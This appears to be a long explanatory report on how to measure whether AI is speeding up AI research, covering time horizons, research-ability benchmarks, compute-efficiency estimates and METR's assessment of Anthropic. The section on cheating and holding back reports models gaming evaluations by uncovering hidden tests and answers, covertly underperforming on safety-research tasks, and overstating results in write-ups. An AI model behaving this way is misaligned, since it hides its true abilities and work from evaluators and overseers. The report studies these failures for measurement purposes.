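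A likely reason for the gap is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer immediately, as it often can in coding and mathematics. A model can attempt a programming problem thousands of times and have each attempt graded, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was good. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to check. METR's original tasks are easy to check, so they resemble what developers train models to do. The time horizon could therefore grow faster than research ability, just as the number of patents grows faster than invention when inventors become more likely to patent their work.

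It is unclear how large this gap is or whether it is closing. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR had only a few judgement tasks. Going from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year could be fast or slow progress, because nobody can convert those grades into hours. METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Each score requires an expert's time, and experts can disagree.

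### Human times and tidy tasks

Faisal reports that METR estimated most of the human times in the new suite instead of measuring them. Even measured times can be wrong. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, although their failures suggest that the task is harder than the successful times imply. Counting these failures raised models' horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. With an error of that size, the correct figure for METR's 27-hour estimate could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

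The doubling time is much more reliable, and changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is too long by the same factor, so is every model's horizon, and the growth rate stays the same. However, ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR tested stronger people on the harder tasks. The longest tasks would then appear too short compared with the others, and the horizon would really be growing faster than METR estimates.

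The people METR uses to time its tasks also start each one with little background, as a new employee or freelancer would. Someone who knows a company's code could often finish the same work sooner, so a model that matches the newcomer may still be a poor substitute for an experienced employee.

Real research also has fewer clear criteria for success. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of running automated tests. For example, code can pass every test but be too badly organised for a colleague to merge. METR says benchmarks may overstate what AI can do in practice partly because they tend to favour work that is easy to evaluate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) put 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data at 33 times OpenAI's own figure for real work and 41 times Google's,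 though differences between the tasks could account for much of this gap.

### Cheating and holding back

A model can also pass a test without doing the task. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR said that its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts.

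Suppose a model attempts 100 eight-hour tasks, solves 60 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 20. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if the evaluator drops those attempts and 80% if cheating counts as success. With a curve as steep as GPT-5's, these rates imply horizons of about 13, 31 and 44 hours. None of the three is obviously correct, because a model that cheated on a task might or might not have been able to solve it honestly. Undetected cheating adds to the error because it counts as success under all three rules.

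Models can also score below their real ability. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when coding tasks were presented as research on making AI more capable, but about 10% when matched tasks were presented as safety research. The model didn't disclose that it was doing worse work. An evaluator who used only the safety version would have underestimated its ability by more than a third. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no such gap, so comparing the two models on the safety version alone would also have misrepresented the progress between them.

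### Tests closer to research

Some newer tests are meant to measure the stages of research that time horizons mostly leave out. When METR (2026) assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, it used just five tasks. One was a low-budget contest to train a small language model quickly, and another required the model to rate conceptual arguments. Three other tests from 2026 gave seemingly contradictory results on whether AI can do research.

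The most favourable result comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran every experiment, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison of how well models chose ideas and analysed results. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 used experiment compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those attempts. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that the best model at the start of that period was only about a quarter as efficient as the best human attempts.

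If Anthropic used all its experiment compute 2.3 times as efficiently, the effect would be the same as having 2.3 times as much. In Greenblatt's formula, this would make algorithmic progress about 1.45 times as fast (2.3^0.45). But the eight tasks may not represent a company's whole research programme, and Anthropic's own researchers may be better at choosing experiments than the recruited experts were.

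Another test of research judgement gave a much less favourable result. In Anthropic's TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation), models predict which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 did only slightly better than chance, and the other leading models couldn't be told apart from guessing. Human researchers agreed with the test's answers an estimated 77% of the time. With only 92 comparisons, guessing would often score anywhere from 40% to 60%, so the test could easily miss a modest amount of judgement. TASTE also measures agreement with researchers, whereas TasteVal measures how well the chosen experiments work, so a model could do well on TasteVal while disagreeing with researchers about which proposals look promising.

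Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 had achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method. Evaluators can therefore use a question like this only until its answer appears in models' training data, after which they need a new one to track progress.

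Despite its poor result, Fable 5 does sometimes produce new ideas. In a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, it introduced new techniques, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their gains from adjusting the length of training, according to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*. Each attempt in such a contest is quick to score, so a model gets almost immediate feedback on whether an idea works.

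*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more freedom. It took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 to answer each one. The agent had six days, $3,000 for its own use of AI, extra money for chips and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues preferred this to anonymous peer review partly because conference decisions are erratic. When NeurIPS ran its review process twice on the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected the second time.

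The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors gave the agents' papers overall scores of two and one out of six, both clear rejections. The agents proposed directions much like those the authors had taken, but tested them on small datasets they had assembled by hand or generated artificially, and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both dropped their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and finished with over half of their AI budget unspent. They also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which identified many of the flaws that the human graders later found and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software reproduced nearly all of these failures.

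The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. There were also only two papers. But bias alone doesn't easily explain the low scores, because the AI reviewers had also rejected the papers.

| | TasteVal | Epoch AI's invention test | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given to the AI | A research task and a coding agent | A goal and a budget for experiments | A research question and a budget |
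| Left to the AI | Experiments and conclusions | A new training method | The whole study, including what would count as an answer |
| Human comparison | Best attempt by recruited experts | A successful recent method | The standard for a leading conference |
| Main result | 2.3 times as efficient | 15% and 2% of the gain | Two rejections |

Part of the disagreement comes from the age of the models. On TasteVal's trend, a model six months behind Opus 5.5 would have been only about 60% as efficient as the best expert. Opus 5.5 might also have done better than the older models that Kirgis and colleagues used.

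The human baseline also gets harder to match from left to right in the table. TasteVal compares a model with people who attempted the same task. Epoch AI compared models with a method that people know about because it worked. If 50 teams each try an idea and one succeeds, a model that has to match that team is up against the best of 50 attempts. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the authors had spent months on their questions, while the agents had six days.

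But the tests also measure different abilities, which probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. In TasteVal, someone else has already turned the problem into a task on which efficiency can be measured. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agent had to decide what evidence would settle the question and recognise when it needed to start again. The results are consistent if current models search well once they have a clear target but are weaker at choosing the target and recognising when they have missed it. This interpretation is tentative, because one test has only eight tasks, another covers two papers and the third uses a single method. The interpretation would also explain a November result from Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), which tested six models on the organisation's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its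 employees, including the two with the highest scores on its capability index.

### Why ability comes before automation

A company will hand over a task only if delegating it saves effort, and that depends on more than the horizon. Suppose a task takes a person t hours, a model succeeds with probability p, and a person needs c hours to check the result and redoes the task from scratch if the model has failed. The expected human time is then:

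c + (1 − p) × t

Delegating a task to an AI saves human time only if checking the result takes less time than the AI's chance of success multiplied by the time a person would need to do the task. Suppose a task takes a person 27 hours, the AI has a 50% chance of success, and a person redoes the task if the AI fails. If checking takes three hours, the expected human time falls to 16.5 hours. If checking takes 14 hours, the expected time is 27.5 hours, which is longer than if a person did the task from the start. Checking code against a set of tests may take minutes, but checking whether a study answers its question can take almost as long as doing the study. AI with the same time horizon on both kinds of task could therefore automate much of coding but very little analysis.

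A company that needs more reliable work has to delegate shorter tasks. If the newest models' success rates fall as steeply with task length as GPT-5's, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of only about five hours.

Adoption takes time even when delegation would be useful. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, but according to Anthropic, AI completed only 1% of the company's R&D work with just high-level supervision in March. From March to August, that share grew 26-fold, while a horizon doubling every 3.6 months would have grown about 2.6-fold. Better models and wider adoption both contributed to the growth in that share, and time horizons can't separate their effects.

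Time horizons are most useful as an early warning. When models fail at nearly all tasks longer than a few minutes, companies can't have handed them much of their research, even if executives say otherwise. A long horizon supports only the weaker conclusion that a company could automate a good deal of well-specified work if it has easy ways to check the results. Finding out whether it has done so requires the company's records from the following months.

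## Compute efficiency of AI training

Compute efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to train a model to a fixed level of performance. If reaching a given score took 100 units of computing power last year and takes 50 this year, efficiency has doubled. Computing power is usually counted in floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as one multiplication. Unlike tests of research ability, which measure what a model could contribute to AI research, compute efficiency measures what the research has produced, whether people or AI systems did it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues include it among their metrics because large and sustained efficiency gains should follow if automation speeds up the discovery of better algorithms and data.

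Researchers report these gains either as a halving time or as a yearly factor. If the compute needed for a fixed score halves every h months, then:

yearly gain = 2^(12 / h)

If the compute needed to train a model to a given performance halves every 8 months, efficiency grows by a factor of 2.8 a year. If it halves every 4 months, the factor is 8. As with time horizons, the second pace is twice as fast as the first, though its yearly factor is almost three times as large. Halving times are therefore a better guide than yearly factors to whether research has sped up.

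### Retraining to an old score

The most direct method is to train old and new designs to the same score and count the operations. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the current wave of interest in neural networks. For most of the later designs, they ran the training themselves and noted when each one matched AlexNet. The compute used was:

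training compute = operations per image × images per pass × passes through the data

EfficientNet, a 2019 design, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass, so it needed 44 times less compute. The compute required halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency grew 1.7 times a year.

The measured gain depends on when the original designers stopped training. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. Stopping there would have made the gain 30-fold instead of 44-fold, but over seven years this lengthens the halving time by less than two months. The training settings mattered more. Hernandez and Brown changed how quickly the newer networks adjusted during training, which often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four but hardly affected their final accuracy.

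### Fitting a trend to published models

Retraining the largest models costs too much for outsiders, so most later estimates are statistical. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

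L is the model's error in predicting text, N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that no model can remove. The other letters are constants. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues then assumed that better methods have the same effect as increasing N and D, each by a steady percentage a year. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. If effective model size and effective data each doubled every 16 months because of better methods, effective compute would double every 8 months.

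The central estimate was that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. If research had gone twice as fast throughout, the halving time would have been 4.2 months, only just outside that interval. The method is therefore too imprecise to detect quickly that AI has started to speed up research.

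Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced text prediction with a capability score that combines 38 benchmarks:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained with a single recipe at several sizes. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so compute efficiency grew by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year. With k from the LLaMA 2 family alone, the factor is 4, and with k from LLaMA 3.1 it is 20. When capability appears to rise less with compute, the formula attributes more of the progress to better methods. The result therefore depends heavily on the estimate of k, which for each family is a slope fitted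 to only four models.

Trends like these also assume that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that this assumption could have made the 2024 estimate of the growth rate up to nine times too high. The assumption is certainly false, since *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 models and found that some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Even within a single company, the most efficient tenth of models were at least 41 times as efficient as the least efficient tenth.

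### Catching up and moving ahead

Some of the highest estimates measure how quickly less compute is needed to match a level of performance already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, finds the models that reached each level with the least compute so far and draws a line through them. The weighted average is an efficiency gain of about 60 times a year, which means the compute needed halves every two months. A commenter on the forum version of the post calls this an overestimate but also considers 3 times a year too low for this kind of progress.

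Fitting a trend line to only a few models can give absurd estimates of how fast compute efficiency is improving. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around one-fifth of the training compute. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

The compute needed to match older models can fall quickly even while progress at the frontier depends mainly on spending. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute major developers needed for a fairly low score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell by a factor of 50 in just over two years. But the best model at the end of their data used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best one at the start, while methods shared across the industry became only 7.5 times as efficient. They attribute 80–90%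 of performance at the frontier to compute. AI that helped small developers imitate last year's models would greatly reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed score without necessarily speeding up the development of more capable models.

### When a bigger budget looks like a better method

Extending the 2024 trend implied that language-model training had become about 22,000 times as efficient in nine years. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the individual inventions behind the gains. They trained small models with and without well-known improvements, most of which each saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements made a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, the older design it replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7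 times.

They propose that some inventions save more compute in larger training runs. When they set a more demanding target, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 times to 29 times, although neither design had changed. Extending the two curves to 2023 training budgets gave an early transformer an advantage of 352 times. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. The two inventions whose benefit depends on scale account for 88% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

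Because efficiency gains depend on scale, efficiency can appear to improve without any new research. Suppose a company always uses the same modern transformer, which activates only part of its network for each piece of text, and trains it with 4.1 times as much compute each year. The model's efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to the LSTM but stays constant relative to an ordinary transformer, because it is twice as efficient as the ordinary transformer at any scale. Both calculations are correct, so a growth rate means little without a stated reference model.

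Measured efficiency can also understate the effect of automated research. Cunningham and colleagues compare measured algorithmic progress to total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that labour and capital don't account for. They describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only if there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, automated research could greatly improve algorithms, but the measured efficiency of actual models would barely change until the company could afford larger training runs.

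The evidence for scale dependence relies on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, about 100,000 times less than the 2023 budgets to which Gundlach and colleagues applied the results. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a 25% change in the gap between the two slopes would put the total efficiency gain anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times. Over eleven years, that is 1.8 to 2.6 times a year, so the yearly rate is much less sensitive to the gap than the total is. Epoch AI also notes that models improved in the year before its February 2026 article without much growth in training compute. Scale dependence doesn't explain that improvement well, but better data might.

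Two later tests held the scale fixed. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach used contests in which people train a small language model to a set target as fast as possible, and estimated an efficiency gain of about 1.6 times a year with data and model size unchanged. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) retrained combinations of public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At the largest compute budget they tried, 10^19 operations, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. Together, the newest recipe and newest data improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, which is less than the factor of 44 that comes from multiplying the two separate savings.

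We would expect these low rates if the largest gains appeared only at scale. But the rates could also be low because both tests leave out other sources of progress, including most of what developers do to a model after its initial training.

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers trained to AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7× |
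| Gundlach and colleagues | Known inventions, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | Small models retrained with public recipes and data | 1.6× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmark score of leading models | 6× |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level of capability | 60× |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, including later stages | 10× |

Epoch AI's best guess has an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. Anson Ho, who made this estimate and also led the 2024 and 2025 ones, says the figure might change from one day to the next.

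### What else moves the estimate

Measured gains in efficiency depend on the benchmark, because research doesn't improve every skill equally. Mertens and colleagues' estimate of shared progress is 7.5 times with MMLU-Pro and 11 times with competition mathematics. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the best score that developers could expect from a given amount of initial training compute. On four of six benchmarks, that score barely changed between older and newer models, but in mathematics it kept rising. Someone tracking one of the four would have seen little progress in efficiency. Developers can also train on material that resembles a popular benchmark, which lowers the compute needed to reach a given score on it more than the compute needed for useful work.

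Better training data is another source of gains that people often credit to algorithms. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that data explains most of these gains, and Patel and Han's experiment supports this at small scale. Patel and Han warn that the advantage of better data may shrink in large models, which can absorb a lot of mediocre text, and that many improved training recipes were valuable mainly because they stopped large runs from failing. Gains from data still count when tracking automation, because preparing data is part of AI research. Ryan Greenblatt told them that much of this work is trying a dataset and checking the results, which automated researchers could do. But a company can also buy better data from suppliers, and an efficiency gain from a larger data budget is little evidence of automation.

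Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes compute efficiency harder to measure. In Epoch AI's example, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance and took 3% as much compute to train. That is about a 33-fold efficiency gain if we count only DistilBERT's training, but DistilBERT could not exist without BERT, and training both took 103% of BERT's compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason, but outsiders can't always tell which models are distilled.

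Most estimates also miss much of what happens after pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI estimates that the benefit of early reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, was equivalent to roughly a tenfold saving in compute on some benchmarks. Developers rarely disclose how much compute they spend on these later stages. If a company moves compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning and an observer counts only pretraining, the model will seem to have reached its score with far less compute than it used. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer, which measures of training efficiency don't include.

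The price of using a model with a given level of performance can fall while training becomes less efficient, because a developer can train a small model for much longer than usual to make it cheap to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that making a model ten times cheaper to run this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. It also cites prices for fixed performance falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, though these declines also reflect cheaper chips and changes in pricing. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to remove those influences and estimates that algorithms made models about 3 times as efficient to use each year. That is close to the 2024 estimate for training, but as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues, the two figures describe different things, so their agreement doesn't confirm either one.

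Finally, leading companies keep their training compute secret, so observers have to guess it. Suppose two models a year apart have the same score, and an observer estimates that the first took 100 units of compute and the second took 25. The apparent efficiency gain is fourfold. If the second model really took 50 units, the gain was twofold, and if it took 12.5, the gain was eightfold.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that better algorithms can produce new kinds of capability as well as save compute. Even a perfect estimate of the compute saved in reaching a fixed score would miss these new capabilities, because there is no earlier compute figure to compare them with.

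### Who or what produced the gain

Compute efficiency is closer to what people want to know than lines of code or hours of agent use, because it measures the progress that these are supposed to produce. But it doesn't show what caused that progress, because companies have been adding experiment compute, staff and AI labour at the same time, and each should make research faster.

The inputs to AI research are growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Suppose a company's halving time falls from 8 months to 4, meaning its research goes twice as fast, while its experiment compute triples. In Greenblatt's formula, with an exponent of 0.45 on compute and 0.55 on labour, the extra compute speeds research up by a factor of 1.64. The remaining factor of 1.22 must come from labour, which would have to increase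 1.44-fold. If the company also hired 44% more researchers of the same quality, AI need not have contributed anything. If staff numbers stayed the same, AI could have made each researcher 1.44 times as productive.

It is hard to tell from past data which inputs drive algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that only experiment compute does, partly to keep the model simple. In other models described by Epoch AI, only research effort matters. When compute and effort rise together, both kinds of model can fit the same history, but their predictions differ greatly if AI labour multiplies and the number of chips doesn't.

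A sudden acceleration isn't proof of automation either. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the capability of leading models began to rise 1.95 times as fast around April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models came out. AI labour is an unlikely explanation, because even the tools of early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down in METR's trial. Their method also produces many false alarms, detecting an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulations that had none.

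A steady pace of efficiency gains could hide automation. Hernandez and Brown thought growing investment had probably been important in sustaining the gains they measured, because good ideas tend to get harder to find. If research would otherwise have slowed by a fifth and AI made up the difference, the halving time wouldn't change.

### Separating AI from chips and staff

Writing for Epoch AI in November 2025, Ho and Whitfill called for experiments on the grounds that the existing data and assumptions were too weak. One that would address this problem is to vary AI and compute independently. A company could randomly assign research teams to an older or a newer AI model and to a normal or a tripled allowance of chips, then ask each team to reduce the compute needed to train a small model to a fixed score. Using an older model instead of no AI would avoid the refusals that spoiled METR's second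 trial. The results might look like this, with invented numbers for the efficiency gained in eight weeks:

| | Older AI model | Newer AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Normal chips | 10% | 14% |
| Three times the chips | 16% | 25% |

An outsider usually sees only a change like the one from 10% to 25%, where both inputs grew. In the other two groups, the newer AI alone adds 4 points and the extra chips alone add 6. The remaining 5 points appear only when a team has both, so no calculation can assign them to AI or to chips alone. These 5 points would also be evidence that a shortage of chips limits what AI labour can achieve.

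A small experiment can't show whether an idea will work in a large model. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale. A company would need to retest the ideas that worked in small experiments at several larger sizes and report the compute saved at each one.

Companies could also learn a lot from ordinary records. Each year, a company could train models with last year's recipe and this year's at the same few budgets, so that it wouldn't mistake the effect of larger training runs for better methods. For every change it adopted, it could record whether a person or an AI system proposed it, how many hours people spent on it and how much compute the tests used. METR had no such experiment when it attributed part of Anthropic's acceleration to AI and the rest to other causes.

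## METR's assessment of Anthropic: from a capability index to AI's contribution

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the fullest public attempt to infer AI's contribution to AI research from indicators. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the speed-up came from AI. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people studied internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The data covered benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse the data. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026), so it had to rely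 on Anthropic's own test results.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. As a result, outsiders can check part of METR's conclusion about the speed of improvement but very little of its conclusion about AI's contribution.

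METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it isn't necessarily stronger than what METR published. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where a redaction mattered.

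There is some reason to trust METR's judgement here. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it wasn't just confirming what it already believed. However, METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised the redactions. One team member had also received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR assigned a colleague without that conflict to review the person's work.

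### How a capability index works

No single benchmark can track several years of progress, because early models fail nearly all of a hard test and later models pass nearly all of an easy one. A capability index puts models on one scale even when they have taken different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew out of the study of 38 benchmarks by Ho, Denain and colleagues. Their method assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

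expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a hard one has a difficulty of 150, and α is 0.1 for both:

| Model's capability | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark |
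|---|---|---|
| 140 | 73% | 27% |
| 150 | 88% | 50% |
| 160 | 95% | 73% |

If one model takes only the easy test and scores 73%, and another takes only the hard test and scores 50%, the index puts them at 140 and 150. It can compare them because other models have taken both tests, and those models' scores show how much harder the second test is.

The index becomes less precise as models approach full marks. An error of one percentage point in a benchmark score changes a model's estimated capability by about 0.4 points if the model scores 50%, but by about 2.2 points if it scores 95%. This matters for METR's assessment because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

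The slope of the index is the number of points that new models gain per year. The size of a point is arbitrary, but it doesn't affect the ratio between two slopes, just as a temperature that rises twice as fast in Celsius also rises twice as fast in Fahrenheit. The ratio does depend on how the index spaces easy and hard tasks. Suppose a company's models gain 15 points one year and 30 the next. If the second year's gains were on hard tasks, and the index spaces those tasks twice as far apart as it should, the company progressed at the same pace in both years.

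As with compute efficiency, doubling the pace of progress squares the yearly factor rather than doubling it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives an example. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. At twice that pace, one year brings two normal years of progress, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

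### The estimate and its range

METR used Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI. In the main analysis, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic seemed to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years to October 2025.

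| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9× |
| Uncertainty in the models' scores | 1.5× to 2.8× |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the spacing problem, which is at least as important. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Judging by the published index alone, Anthropic may therefore have hardly accelerated at all.

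The lower figure for all developers could have two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the recent increase look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the combined data a poor guide to Anthropic's own pace. METR could not determine which explanation was right.

METR's overall estimate of about two also draws on the redacted evidence, and not everyone on the team agreed with it. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer program or a language model can grade. Models could be improving more slowly at the judgement tasks on which METR's own tests found them weaker.

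### What unreleased models add

An outsider who tracks only product launches can miss a model that is already helping Anthropic's researchers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that the company did not plan to release an internal model that seemed more powerful than Mythos. METR could include such models and date them by when most Anthropic employees got access.

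Dates matter because the index measures progress per year. Suppose a company finishes a better model every six months but starts waiting three months longer before each launch. Launches during the changeover would be nine months apart, and research would appear to have slowed by a third.

According to Mowshowitz, adding the unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration to about 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model. More importantly, it affected a dispute about Claude Mythos Preview, which had scored far above the earlier trend in April 2026.

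*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that jump, considered whether Mythos was just an unusually large model. It cited leaked information that Mythos belonged to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If Anthropic had made a one-off increase in training compute, later models might return to a slower pace. But the analysis's rough guess at the compute used, about 10^27 operations, was close to the longer industry trend, so size alone might not explain the jump. The analysis also considered whether Anthropic tunes its models to its internal benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's scores look better than Epoch AI's independent ones.

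Later models can help to distinguish a jump from a lasting acceleration. Here are three invented histories, each starting from a trend of 15 index points a year:

| What happens | Gain after 6 months | Gain after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| The pace doubles | 15 | 30 |
| One model jumps by 7.5 points, then the old pace resumes | 15 | 22.5 |
| One model jumps by 3 points, and the pace rises 1.6-fold | 15 | 27 |

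After six months, all three histories look the same. After twelve, the second has fallen well behind the first, but the third is only three points behind, which could easily be noise.

The real data look similar. With the newer unreleased models included, METR found a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph and agreed that a jump alone didn't fit, but found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted quite well. The ratio was 1.69 when the steeper slope started ten weeks after Mythos, to give researchers time to make use of it.

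Another test is to remove the Mythos models. In dprkay's replot, the remaining models, mainly Opus, rose by about 35 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. An unusually large Mythos can't directly explain an acceleration among smaller models, but it could explain it indirectly if Anthropic trained them on Mythos's outputs. In that case, part of their gain would be catching up, and their trend would flatten as they got closer to Mythos.

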